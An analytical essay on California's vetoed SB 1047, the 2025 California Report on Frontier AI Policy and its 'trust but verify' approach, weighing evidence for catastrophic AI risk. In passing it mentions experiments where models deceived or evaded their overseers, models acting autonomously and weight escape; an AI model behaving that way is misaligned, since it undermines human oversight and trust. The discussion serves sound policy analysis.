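# How California's SB 53 and the 2025 frontier AI policy report answered the objection that catastrophic AI risk is speculative

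## What was the objection to SB 1047, and why did the governor veto it?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which California's legislature had passed to prevent catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. A group of academics working at his request then published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (the California Report). A year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a narrower bill on the same subject that builds on the report. Opponents of SB 1047 had emphasized that no AI disaster of the kind it was meant to prevent had yet occurred. Their speculative-risk objection was that catastrophic AI harms are too hypothetical, or too thinly evidenced, to justify legal duties on developers.

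These developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a chemistry paper. To train a model, developers use computers to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers find the measure useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about how reliable that guide is.

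In this debate, catastrophic harm means mass deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model might also cause such harm while acting with little human supervision.

### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, Wiener amended it substantially on August 15, the Assembly passed the new version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved that version 30 to 9.

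The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill defined a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on extra data) counted as a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million threshold.

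The bill sought to prevent what it called "critical harm". This covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other comparably grave harms. The legislature put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already pose.

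Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The standard throughout was reasonable care, a term from negligence law. It required developers to do what a careful developer would do in the circumstances, but did not require them to guarantee that nothing would go wrong.

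Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, a senior officer would sign an annual statement, and the developer would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the compute thresholds, the audit rules and the state's safety guidance. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required large cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

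SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over violations. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Because the final text allowed penalties for an imminent threat and still let the attorney general seek an injunction, KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* slightly overstated the August amendments when it described them as ending the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

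### What opponents meant by "speculative"

In the summer of 2024, critics of SB 1047 used "speculative", "hypothetical" and "science fiction" to make at least three different claims, each with different implications for policy. If the harms are imaginary, no law is needed. If they are possible but poorly evidenced, the sensible response is to gather evidence, perhaps with a less demanding law in the meantime. And if model size is the wrong thing to regulate, a law aimed at something else could be as strict as legislators want.

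The claim that the harms are imaginary came mostly from commentators. Ars Technica quoted the tech policy writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accused the bill's backers of "fictional fears", and Daniel Jeffries, a prominent figure in the AI community, who said its drafters were nonprofits "that believe in the end of the world by sentient machine". Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, came close to this when he complained to KQED about startups hiring lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

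Jeffries's argument is about the drafters' beliefs and mostly doesn't address the bill's contents. An attack on a power grid does not need a sentient machine. Wiener (2024) made this reply at length in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, writing that the bill focused on novel pathogens and massive cyberattacks, not "Terminator" scenarios. He added that two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had themselves named chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as a potential threat from their models, and he cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. This seems enough to answer the charge that the risks were "imaginary". But it shows only what experts expected, and someone who wanted proof of harm could accept all of it and still not be persuaded.

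Wiener also slightly oversimplified the bill. Its definition of critical harm covered models acting on their own, and its list of reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the escape of a model's weights. Readers who saw a concern about runaway machines in the text were right.

The opponents with the better arguments accepted that the harms might be real but disputed the evidence for them. The clearest example is an August 7, 2024 letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or new weapons, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She also wrote that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were so underdeveloped that developers had no standardized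 way to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance that did not yet exist.

Other critics made only one half of the objection. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues called for regulation "grounded in evidence" in *Open Letter*, a veto request with 228 signatories from universities and startups. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat in Congress, wrote again after the August amendments and still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a strict law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They preferred to keep weapons out of the wrong hands through federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them.

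If no test can show whether a model is dangerous or safe, that is as much a reason for caution as for waiting. Wiener argued in his *Response to Your Letter* that the federal standards agency NIST had already issued detailed draft guidance, that developers had promised governments they would do this sort of testing, and that a legislature that waits for perfectly clear standards will never legislate. The final text also only required developers to "consider" outside guidance, so none would have been penalized simply for missing a standard that no one had written. But Lofgren was right that somebody would have to bear the uncertainty. Because the science was unsettled, a court would have had to decide after a disaster what reasonable care had required, and the developer would have been liable if it had guessed wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) exaggerated this as "untenable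 liability risks regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with a standard of reasonable care.

Lofgren and Eshoo objected to imposing expensive duties on the basis of weak evidence, but not to making companies disclose more evidence. They supported the whistleblower protections and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, because these would make frontier systems "and their true risks" more visible.

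The remaining objection was that a law should regulate what people do with AI, regardless of the model's size. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will ever build a bomb with its product. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024). She called the compute and cost test an "arbitrary threshold" and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse without solving "the very real issues" behind that misuse, but she did not call catastrophic harm imaginary. In Stanford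 Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley thought it "overkill" to apply such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry.

Brookings counted the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses among the genuine disagreements over the bill, as opposed to misdescriptions of it. Regulating uses works well when there is an identifiable user to regulate, such as an employer who screens job applicants with a biased model. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent is already planning a crime and won't comply with rules on use, so any requirement that applies beforehand has to fall on someone further up the chain. Controls on physical materials, as Lofgren and Eshoo suggested, might do that for pathogens, but they would not prevent a cyberattack, which needs no such materials. Ng's motor maker could not promise that nobody would build a bomb,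 but SB 1047 did not require such a promise. A poetry generator would have come under the bill only if it had cost more than $100 million to train.

One of those misdescriptions was Li's claim that every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch". She wrote that this would devastate open-source development, in which companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Wiener answered a few days later that the duty ended once the model left the developer's control, and the final text did limit a "full shutdown" to models and copies that the developer controlled. Li's complaint about liability was better founded, because a developer who released weights could still have been liable for what others did with them if it had failed to take reasonable care beforehand.

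OpenAI also opposed the bill, but its reasons had almost nothing to do with whether the risk was speculative. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe frontier systems and treated weapons risks as serious enough for federal security agencies to handle. It wanted states to stick to "targeted" matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. This argument depends on the danger being real, which sets OpenAI apart from the opponents who spoke of "fictional fears".

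Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers alive, also defended the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it involved no licensing. Because there were experts on both sides, Newsom could not decide simply by deferring to them.

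### The veto message

While Newsom was weighing the bill, he told a conference in San Francisco on September 17, 2024, that he was separating the demonstrable risks of AI from the hypothetical ones, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). The veto message he sent to the Senate on September 29 did not simply dismiss catastrophic risk as hypothetical.

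Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the harms were not imaginary. "I agree with the author," he wrote, "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also disagreed with OpenAI, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

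On the question of evidence, Newsom sided with Lofgren. He wrote in his veto message that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and that he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His message and Lofgren's August letter both contain the words "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". That may be a coincidence, or they may have read the same briefings. Lofgren commended the veto the day he issued it.

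Newsom did not define "trajectory analysis" in his veto message. Analyzing a trajectory means measuring how quickly models' abilities have been changing and estimating where they will be in a year or two. Such an estimate can justify acting before anyone is hurt. But Newsom also wrote approvingly of bills on "specific, known risks" and of protecting the public against "actual threats", and a disaster that has never happened is not a known risk in that sense. The message therefore contains two standards of evidence, and the risks SB 1047 addressed could meet the first but probably not the second. Wiener thought his bill had already met any reasonable standard. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

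Newsom also agreed that size was the wrong test. Wiener summarized Newsom's objection as being that the bill apparently "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Newsom wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous". He also considered the bill too strict because it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using that system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

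The two complaints are logically consistent. If size is a poor guide to danger, a size test will miss some dangerous small models and burden some harmless large ones. The bill's fixed $100 million floor does support the first complaint, because no yearly update could have brought a cheap model under the law. But Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, so his objection was itself conjecture, even though he considered the bill short of evidence. Covering small models would also put duties on the startups and university labs that Li and Ng wanted to protect. And the tests he offered in place of size (risky settings, critical decisions, sensitive data) suit a hospital or a bank, but would miss a person at home asking a chatbot about pathogens, which is close to the main kind of risk SB 1047 was meant to address.

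Newsom also faced other pressures. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he described SB 1047 as the sort of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". It also reported that Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying state officials on this and dozens of other measures, and that technology executives were among his most generous donors. This suggests some caution about treating the veto message as a complete account of his reasons, though it doesn't show that the reasons he gave were insincere.

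### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also named three people to lead the missing analysis: Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), they would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. Newsom had refused to impose duties on developers over catastrophic risks, but he was willing to have the state investigate them. That day he also signed SB 896, which told the California Office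 of Emergency Services (OES) to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to be wary of the choice of Li. Fortune (2024) noted that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. But she had ended her op-ed by offering to work with Wiener on better legislation, and Wiener said after the veto that he looked forward to engaging with the group. The group's final report came out on June 17, 2025. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as policy built on "an empirical, science-based analysis of the technology's capabilities", which is nearly word for word what Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked.

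## How did the working group argue for acting before harm is observed?

Newsom asked for guardrails based on empirical evidence but did not say what could count as evidence of a disaster that has never happened. Li, Cuéllar, Chayes and twenty colleagues had to answer that question before they could recommend anything. They published a draft on March 18, 2025, collected more than 60 comments and released the final version in June. The draft's reviewers included Bengio, who had defended SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

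In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued roughly that evidence includes sound predictions as well as harms that have already occurred. By that standard, they found growing but inconclusive evidence that frontier models could contribute to catastrophes. They argued that if the state waits for conclusive evidence, it may lose its chance to prevent the harm, because early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse. The state should therefore act now, in their view, with measures that suit what people currently know. For the least certain risks, they mainly had in mind measures that would produce more knowledge, such as disclosure, independent testing and incident reports. They did not endorse any particular bill.

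### Prediction as evidence

In medicine, people who want evidence-based policy often ask for randomized trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for that standard. They accepted as evidence any systematic analysis that considered emerging research and the setting in which people use a technology. They noted, for example, that a knife raises different safety concerns on a playground. The evidence they accepted included comparisons with earlier technologies, simulations of how a risk might develop, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to find ways to make a system misbehave before its users do.

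The working group used nuclear weapons as its example. Nobody has to see one explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage. This is a good argument against someone who accepts only observed harm, and history supports it more strongly than the working group indicated. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima used a uranium design that nobody had tested before.

But the physicists who built that bomb had a theory that let them calculate, from measured properties of uranium, whether a chain reaction would run away and roughly how much energy it would release. No one has a comparable theory for predicting the number of casualties from a model's training compute or test score. The working group itself wrote that AI evaluation lacked rigorous science.

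The nuclear analogy works better for some parts of a feared catastrophe than for others. Biologists know fairly well what a dangerous virus does once it is spreading. They know much less about whether a chatbot could help an untrained person who wants to cause harm make a working virus, which is the step a law on AI models would address. So the nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it doesn't show that the predictions about AI are reliable.

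### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues relied on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the work of 96 experts led by Bengio, for the state of the evidence. They also took from it the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Early rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that has waited may no longer be able to prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same dilemma and warns that early rules could also cause harm.

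Bengio's experts grouped the risks by strength of evidence. They saw clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. They saw unclear but growing evidence for large effects on employment, for AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and for loss of human control over models. Nearly everything SB 1047 was meant to prevent is in the second group. Some experts thought harm of that kind was decades away, and others thought it could arrive within a few months.

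That range was awkward for a group whose task was to supply the "empirical trajectory analysis" mentioned in Newsom's veto message. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. They wrote that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with partial evidence for each view, and they did not use the growth figures to make a forecast. This answer is honest, but it is more a survey of opinion about the trajectory than an analysis of it.

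The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a bacterium, for example, the answer may contain only what a search engine would have found, so the model adds little risk. This test appeals to skeptics of regulation. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) singles it out for praise but is otherwise hostile to the report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who wanted lawmakers to depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks".

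The working group drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same idea. Because nobody yet knew the marginal risk, it wanted rules that would help people find out. The two sides disagree about who should carry the burden until then. Under Casado's position, the public does, because it might be exposed to a danger that nobody has measured. The working group would shift some of that burden to developers by requiring them to produce the measurements. In its discussion of marginal risk, however, the group did not specify how much would justify a stricter duty, so a developer and a regulator could agree on a measurement and still disagree about what to do.

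### What had changed since the veto

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since September 2024, and even since their draft in March. Most of their examples came from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests.

In February 2025, OpenAI rated the risk of its deep research system as "Medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for cybersecurity and for the ability to act without human oversight. The same month, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need its ASL-3 safeguards, which it required for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. In May it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro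 had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. It thought a revised version might, within a few months, reach the critical level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold.

OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of virology questions. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain this ability in the near future.

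These findings prove less than they may first appear to. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, had warned in its comments on the draft that outsiders can do little with a label such as "low" or "medium" unless the developer also explains its methods. Answering questions about virology is also different from growing a virus in a laboratory, and the working group cautioned that exam scores can be a poor guide to what models do in real use. The comparison with virologists also does not measure marginal risk, which would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine.

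Still, three companies with different tests and definitions reported movement in the same direction within about four months. Anthropic also took on the expense of extra safeguards, which counts against the suspicion that the companies were only advertising how powerful their products were. These reports are reasonable evidence that the relevant abilities were growing. They could satisfy a request for trajectory analysis, though not a demand for demonstrated harm. The working group also cited experiments in which models deceived or evaded the people overseeing them, while noting that the effects were so far benign.

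### The internet

Bommasani and colleagues rely mainly on the history of the internet to argue that the chance to regulate can pass. They say its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and their design choices stayed in place after everyone else joined. One warning was a 1976 article in a computing journal that reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security.

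In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, tried to count the computers on the internet by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He couldn't stop it, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 percent of those computers. Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. The working group cited an estimate that cybercrime now costs the United States between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP every year.

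The reviewer for the Internet Governance Project rebutted all this under the heading "Really Bad History". The working group had written that researchers identified the weaknesses "decades earlier" than the 1988 worm. Two decades before the worm, the reviewer pointed out, there was no internet protocol and nobody was working on one. The crimes of 1974 can't have been internet crimes, and the 1976 article blamed the disorder of operating systems. Regulators trying to secure the future internet in 1975 would have had to foresee personal computers and smartphones, and the reviewer thought any controls they imposed would mostly have protected incumbents such as the telephone monopoly. In the reviewer's view, societies can anticipate a technology's effects by three or four years at most, and otherwise have to deal with problems as they come.

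The reviewer seems to be right on the facts, but the working group kept the phrase "decades earlier" in its final version. The GDP estimate is also weaker support than it looks, because nobody knows how much cybercrime better early protocols would have prevented. The history still supports a more modest point, that by the end of 1988 everyone involved had seen what a worm could do to a network that was still small, and that the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial.

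The reviewer's limit of three or four years also weakens the historical argument more than the case for AI rules. OpenAI expected its models to cross its threshold for biological risk soon, well within that limit. The reviewer dismissed the harms in the draft as familiar internet problems, such as "garden-variety malware attacks", but did not include biological weapons among them. The draft did discuss biological weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025).

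### Tobacco and oil

The tobacco case is about companies casting doubt on evidence of harm that already existed. Bommasani and colleagues recounted that studies in the 1950s had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and that the American Cancer Society found in 1954 that smokers had a 52 percent higher death rate. The companies' own research agreed, but one executive wrote that "doubt is our product," and in public the companies emphasized uncertainty and paid for organizations that would call for more studies.

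The federal government first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The weak federal rules then overrode tougher state ones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, and their payments over the first 25 years came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion.

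Smokers were already dying and statisticians had counted the deaths, so the tobacco case isn't an example of acting before harm appears. It is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know and having someone independent check it, but a person who thinks catastrophic AI risk is speculative could accept all of that argument.

The oil industry's history is much more relevant. In 1968, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. They thought its concentration could realistically rise 25 percent by 2000. In the following years, according to Bommasani and colleagues, ExxonMobil's scientists modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. The company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980, the trade association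 published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

A company's own scientists forecast climate harm that had mostly not yet happened, and the company dismissed the forecast as speculative. The forecast was largely right, which is a reason to hesitate before treating "speculative" as an argument. But a company calling a risk speculative doesn't show that the risk is real. The climate projections deserved belief because they rested on well-understood physics and researchers could check them against measured temperatures. AI forecasters have neither advantage to nearly the same degree.

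AI developers have also behaved differently from ExxonMobil, which contradicted its own scientists. Most of the working group's recent evidence came from documents that the developers had published themselves. Several commenters on the draft objected to the comparison for this reason. Bommasani and colleagues agreed in part. They wrote that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies shared the motives of tobacco and oil companies, and that only time would tell whether AI companies lived up to their public commitments. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that AI companies' disclosures were mostly voluntary and that some companies had begun to cut back on them under competitive pressure.

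The working group took one more lesson from climate policy, about costs. It cited the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, which put the long-term loss from unchecked climate change at 5 percent of GDP a year, or up to 20 percent with wider damage included. Reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. If one treats the loss as all or nothing, paying 1 percent to avoid a loss of 5 percent makes sense whenever the payment has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing it. For a loss of 20 percent, a one-in-twenty chance is enough. (Stern's figures already allow for uncertainty, so this is only an illustration.)

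This kind of reasoning is the best justification for acting on inconclusive evidence, but it needs numbers, and nobody has comparable ones for AI. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. If they are right, the calculation can justify a cheap rule but not an expensive one, because the exact probability matters less when the cost is very low.

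### Pesticides, building codes and seat belts

Bommasani and colleagues added three short success stories to counter the impression that regulation arrives late or does damage. Government agencies study how toxic pesticides are and re-evaluate them as knowledge improves, with exemptions for emergencies, and California's farms still took in $59.4 billion in 2023. The state's building rules are detailed enough to limit a step's height to 7.5 inches and require a depth of at least 10 inches, yet builders keep building homes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Seat belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

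These cases are good evidence that a safety rule need not ruin an industry, but not all of them support acting before harm occurs. Pesticide testing tries to predict injuries. Seat belt laws, however, came after decades of road deaths, and the working group credited the building code's success to "significant trial and error". A government cannot rely on trial and error when a single error might kill thousands of people.

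The group acknowledged some of this, writing that society had only a fraction of the time to act on AI that it had taken to act on seat belts. It also noted that a state can regulate buildings and cars within its borders far more easily than software. And people can reduce their risk in a car by buckling up, it added, but they cannot opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

### How the cases were chosen

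The working group explained that it had looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Choosing cases this way makes sense for studying how delay happens, but it reveals little about how often early warnings are right, because it leaves out false alarms.

False alarms are easy to find. The reviewer for the Internet Governance Project mentioned the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who predicted that factory automation would make the unemployment of the Great Depression "look like a picnic". In the mid-1970s, biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create dangerous new germs. They paused some experiments, and in 1976 the US government set strict rules for the laboratories it funded. The feared outbreaks never came, and officials relaxed the rules over the following years.

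A fair sample that included such cases would probably weaken the suggestion that early warnings tend to be right, but it might still strengthen the case for cautious rules. The restrictions on genetic experiments delayed some researchers but did not stop the field, and officials could loosen them as evidence accumulated. Banning factory automation because of Wiener's forecast would have done far more harm. How much harm a mistaken rule would do, and how easily the state could undo it, may matter more than whether the warning was correct.

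According to Bommasani and colleagues, some commenters complained that the cases mostly described successful policies and left out failures. That description fits tobacco and oil poorly, where policy failed for decades. The complaint makes more sense if the commenters meant regulation that backfired, because the group gave no extended example of that.

Casper and colleagues chose their historical cases in much the same way, citing acid rain and the ozone layer alongside tobacco and climate change. But one of their arguments does not depend on which cases they chose. When a kind of accident is rare and sudden, a period without one is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that record had led engineers to neglect warnings. Opponents of SB 1047 who pointed out that no AI catastrophe had happened were relying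 on a similar record, and a much shorter one than most industries have.

### What uncertainty permits

Even when the evidence is inconclusive, lawmakers have to decide which laws it can support. In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Li, Bommasani and Stoica, argued in a joint article that a "highly committal" policy requires a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and objected that five of its authors, including Li, had not disclosed their ties to industry. They also compared Lofgren's letter against SB 1047 with old statements by defenders of the tobacco and oil industries, but cautioned against treating everyone who wants more evidence as one camp.

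Their main argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a bad reason to postpone a label, since people use the label to find out what they are eating. Demanding evidence before regulating can even reduce the evidence available, because companies that expect lawsuits have an incentive not to write their risks down.

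By this standard, Newsom's objection about evidence applied only to part of SB 1047. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, while the duties to run tests, keep records and publish a safety protocol were mostly process. Bommasani and colleagues cited the *Pitfalls* paper in support of "evidence-generating policy", their name for rules whose main purpose is to produce information for later rules. So a group that included several of the researchers Casper had criticized came close to his position. This position also answers the stronger version of the speculative-risk objection, Lofgren's claim that the evidence was thin. The working group largely agreed with her, but treated thin evidence as a reason to pass laws that would produce more.

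Industry critics doubted that such rules would be cheap or well aimed. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, asked the group to explain why new rules were necessary where existing laws already apply. The coalition thought the biggest unknown was how people use models. Summarizing a restaurant menu and summarizing a patient's symptoms are the same technical task with very different risks, and the model's developer may know little about either. That point is fair for medicine but weaker for weapons, where much of what people want to know is what the model itself can do.

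Supporters of stricter regulation thought the working group had asked for too little. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired a California advocacy group on technology and democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. After the final version appeared, he and David Evan Harris, who had reviewed the draft, wrote *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025). They compared Newsom's decision to commission the report with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil companies, which the working group had used as a warning. They also asked how much harm would be enough, and listed scams aimed at the elderly, fake nude images and discriminatory software.

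The working group had already accepted the evidence for all of those harms, so no evidence dilemma justifies waiting on them. But this argument does not cover biological attacks and loss of control. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) offered a stronger criticism for those cases in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*. They argued that legal liability is "well-suited to conditions of uncertainty". A court can examine what went wrong after the event, so the legislature does not have to predict it. If so, uncertainty alone cannot be a reason to prefer disclosure to liability. The main difficulty is that a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should.

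### From the draft to the final version

Bommasani and colleagues published a summary of their changes between March and June. They added the new evidence of risk, said more about how state and federal rules interact, and paid more attention to models that companies use internally before release. They strengthened their criticism of laws that rely on training compute alone. They also acknowledged that mandatory disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment, a problem the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised.

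The center had commended the draft for avoiding "speculative or purely theoretical concerns" while insisting that policy should not merely react to harm. But in a passage of the draft that SiliconANGLE quoted in March, the working group wrote that inaction would be extremely costly "if those who speculate about the most extreme risks are right". In June the group changed this to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks", an edit that is not mentioned in the summary of changes. The new wording gives more credit to the people who fear catastrophe, but the group kept the rest of the sentence, including its admission that "we are uncertain if they will be" right.

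## How is "trust but verify" meant to produce evidence?

A developer knows what data it used to train a model, which dangerous abilities it tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards it added. Everyone outside the company, including the state, knows mostly what the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the law to narrow this gap before lawmakers settled on anything more demanding. They called their approach "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made popular during arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. The state would rely on developers' unmatched expertise about their own models and make sure that other people could check the developers' claims.

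The working group looked to four complementary sources of evidence. Developers would publish what they already know. Independent researchers would test models and find problems the developers had overlooked. Employees could report what a company had left out, and incident reports would show what happened once people were using a model. Officials could then use this evidence to judge whether the risks called for stricter rules.

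The group drew on recent work by its own members and on work by Casper and colleagues for this idea of evidence-generating policy. Casper and colleagues had listed fifteen objectives for such laws, including incident reports, regular monitoring of how people use a model after its release, and documentation of whether a company protects independent testers. They called the objectives "risk-agnostic", meaning that a legislator can support them without first deciding which AI risks are real.

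### What developers would disclose

Bommasani and colleagues named five areas where developers disclosed too little. They wanted developers to explain how they acquire training data, how they protect model weights from theft, which risks they had considered, which safeguards they had added, and how those safeguards related to the risks. They also wanted the results of pre-release tests. When an outside firm had done the testing, they wanted the public to know how much time and access it had, whether the developer had paid it, and whether it was free to publish unfavorable results.

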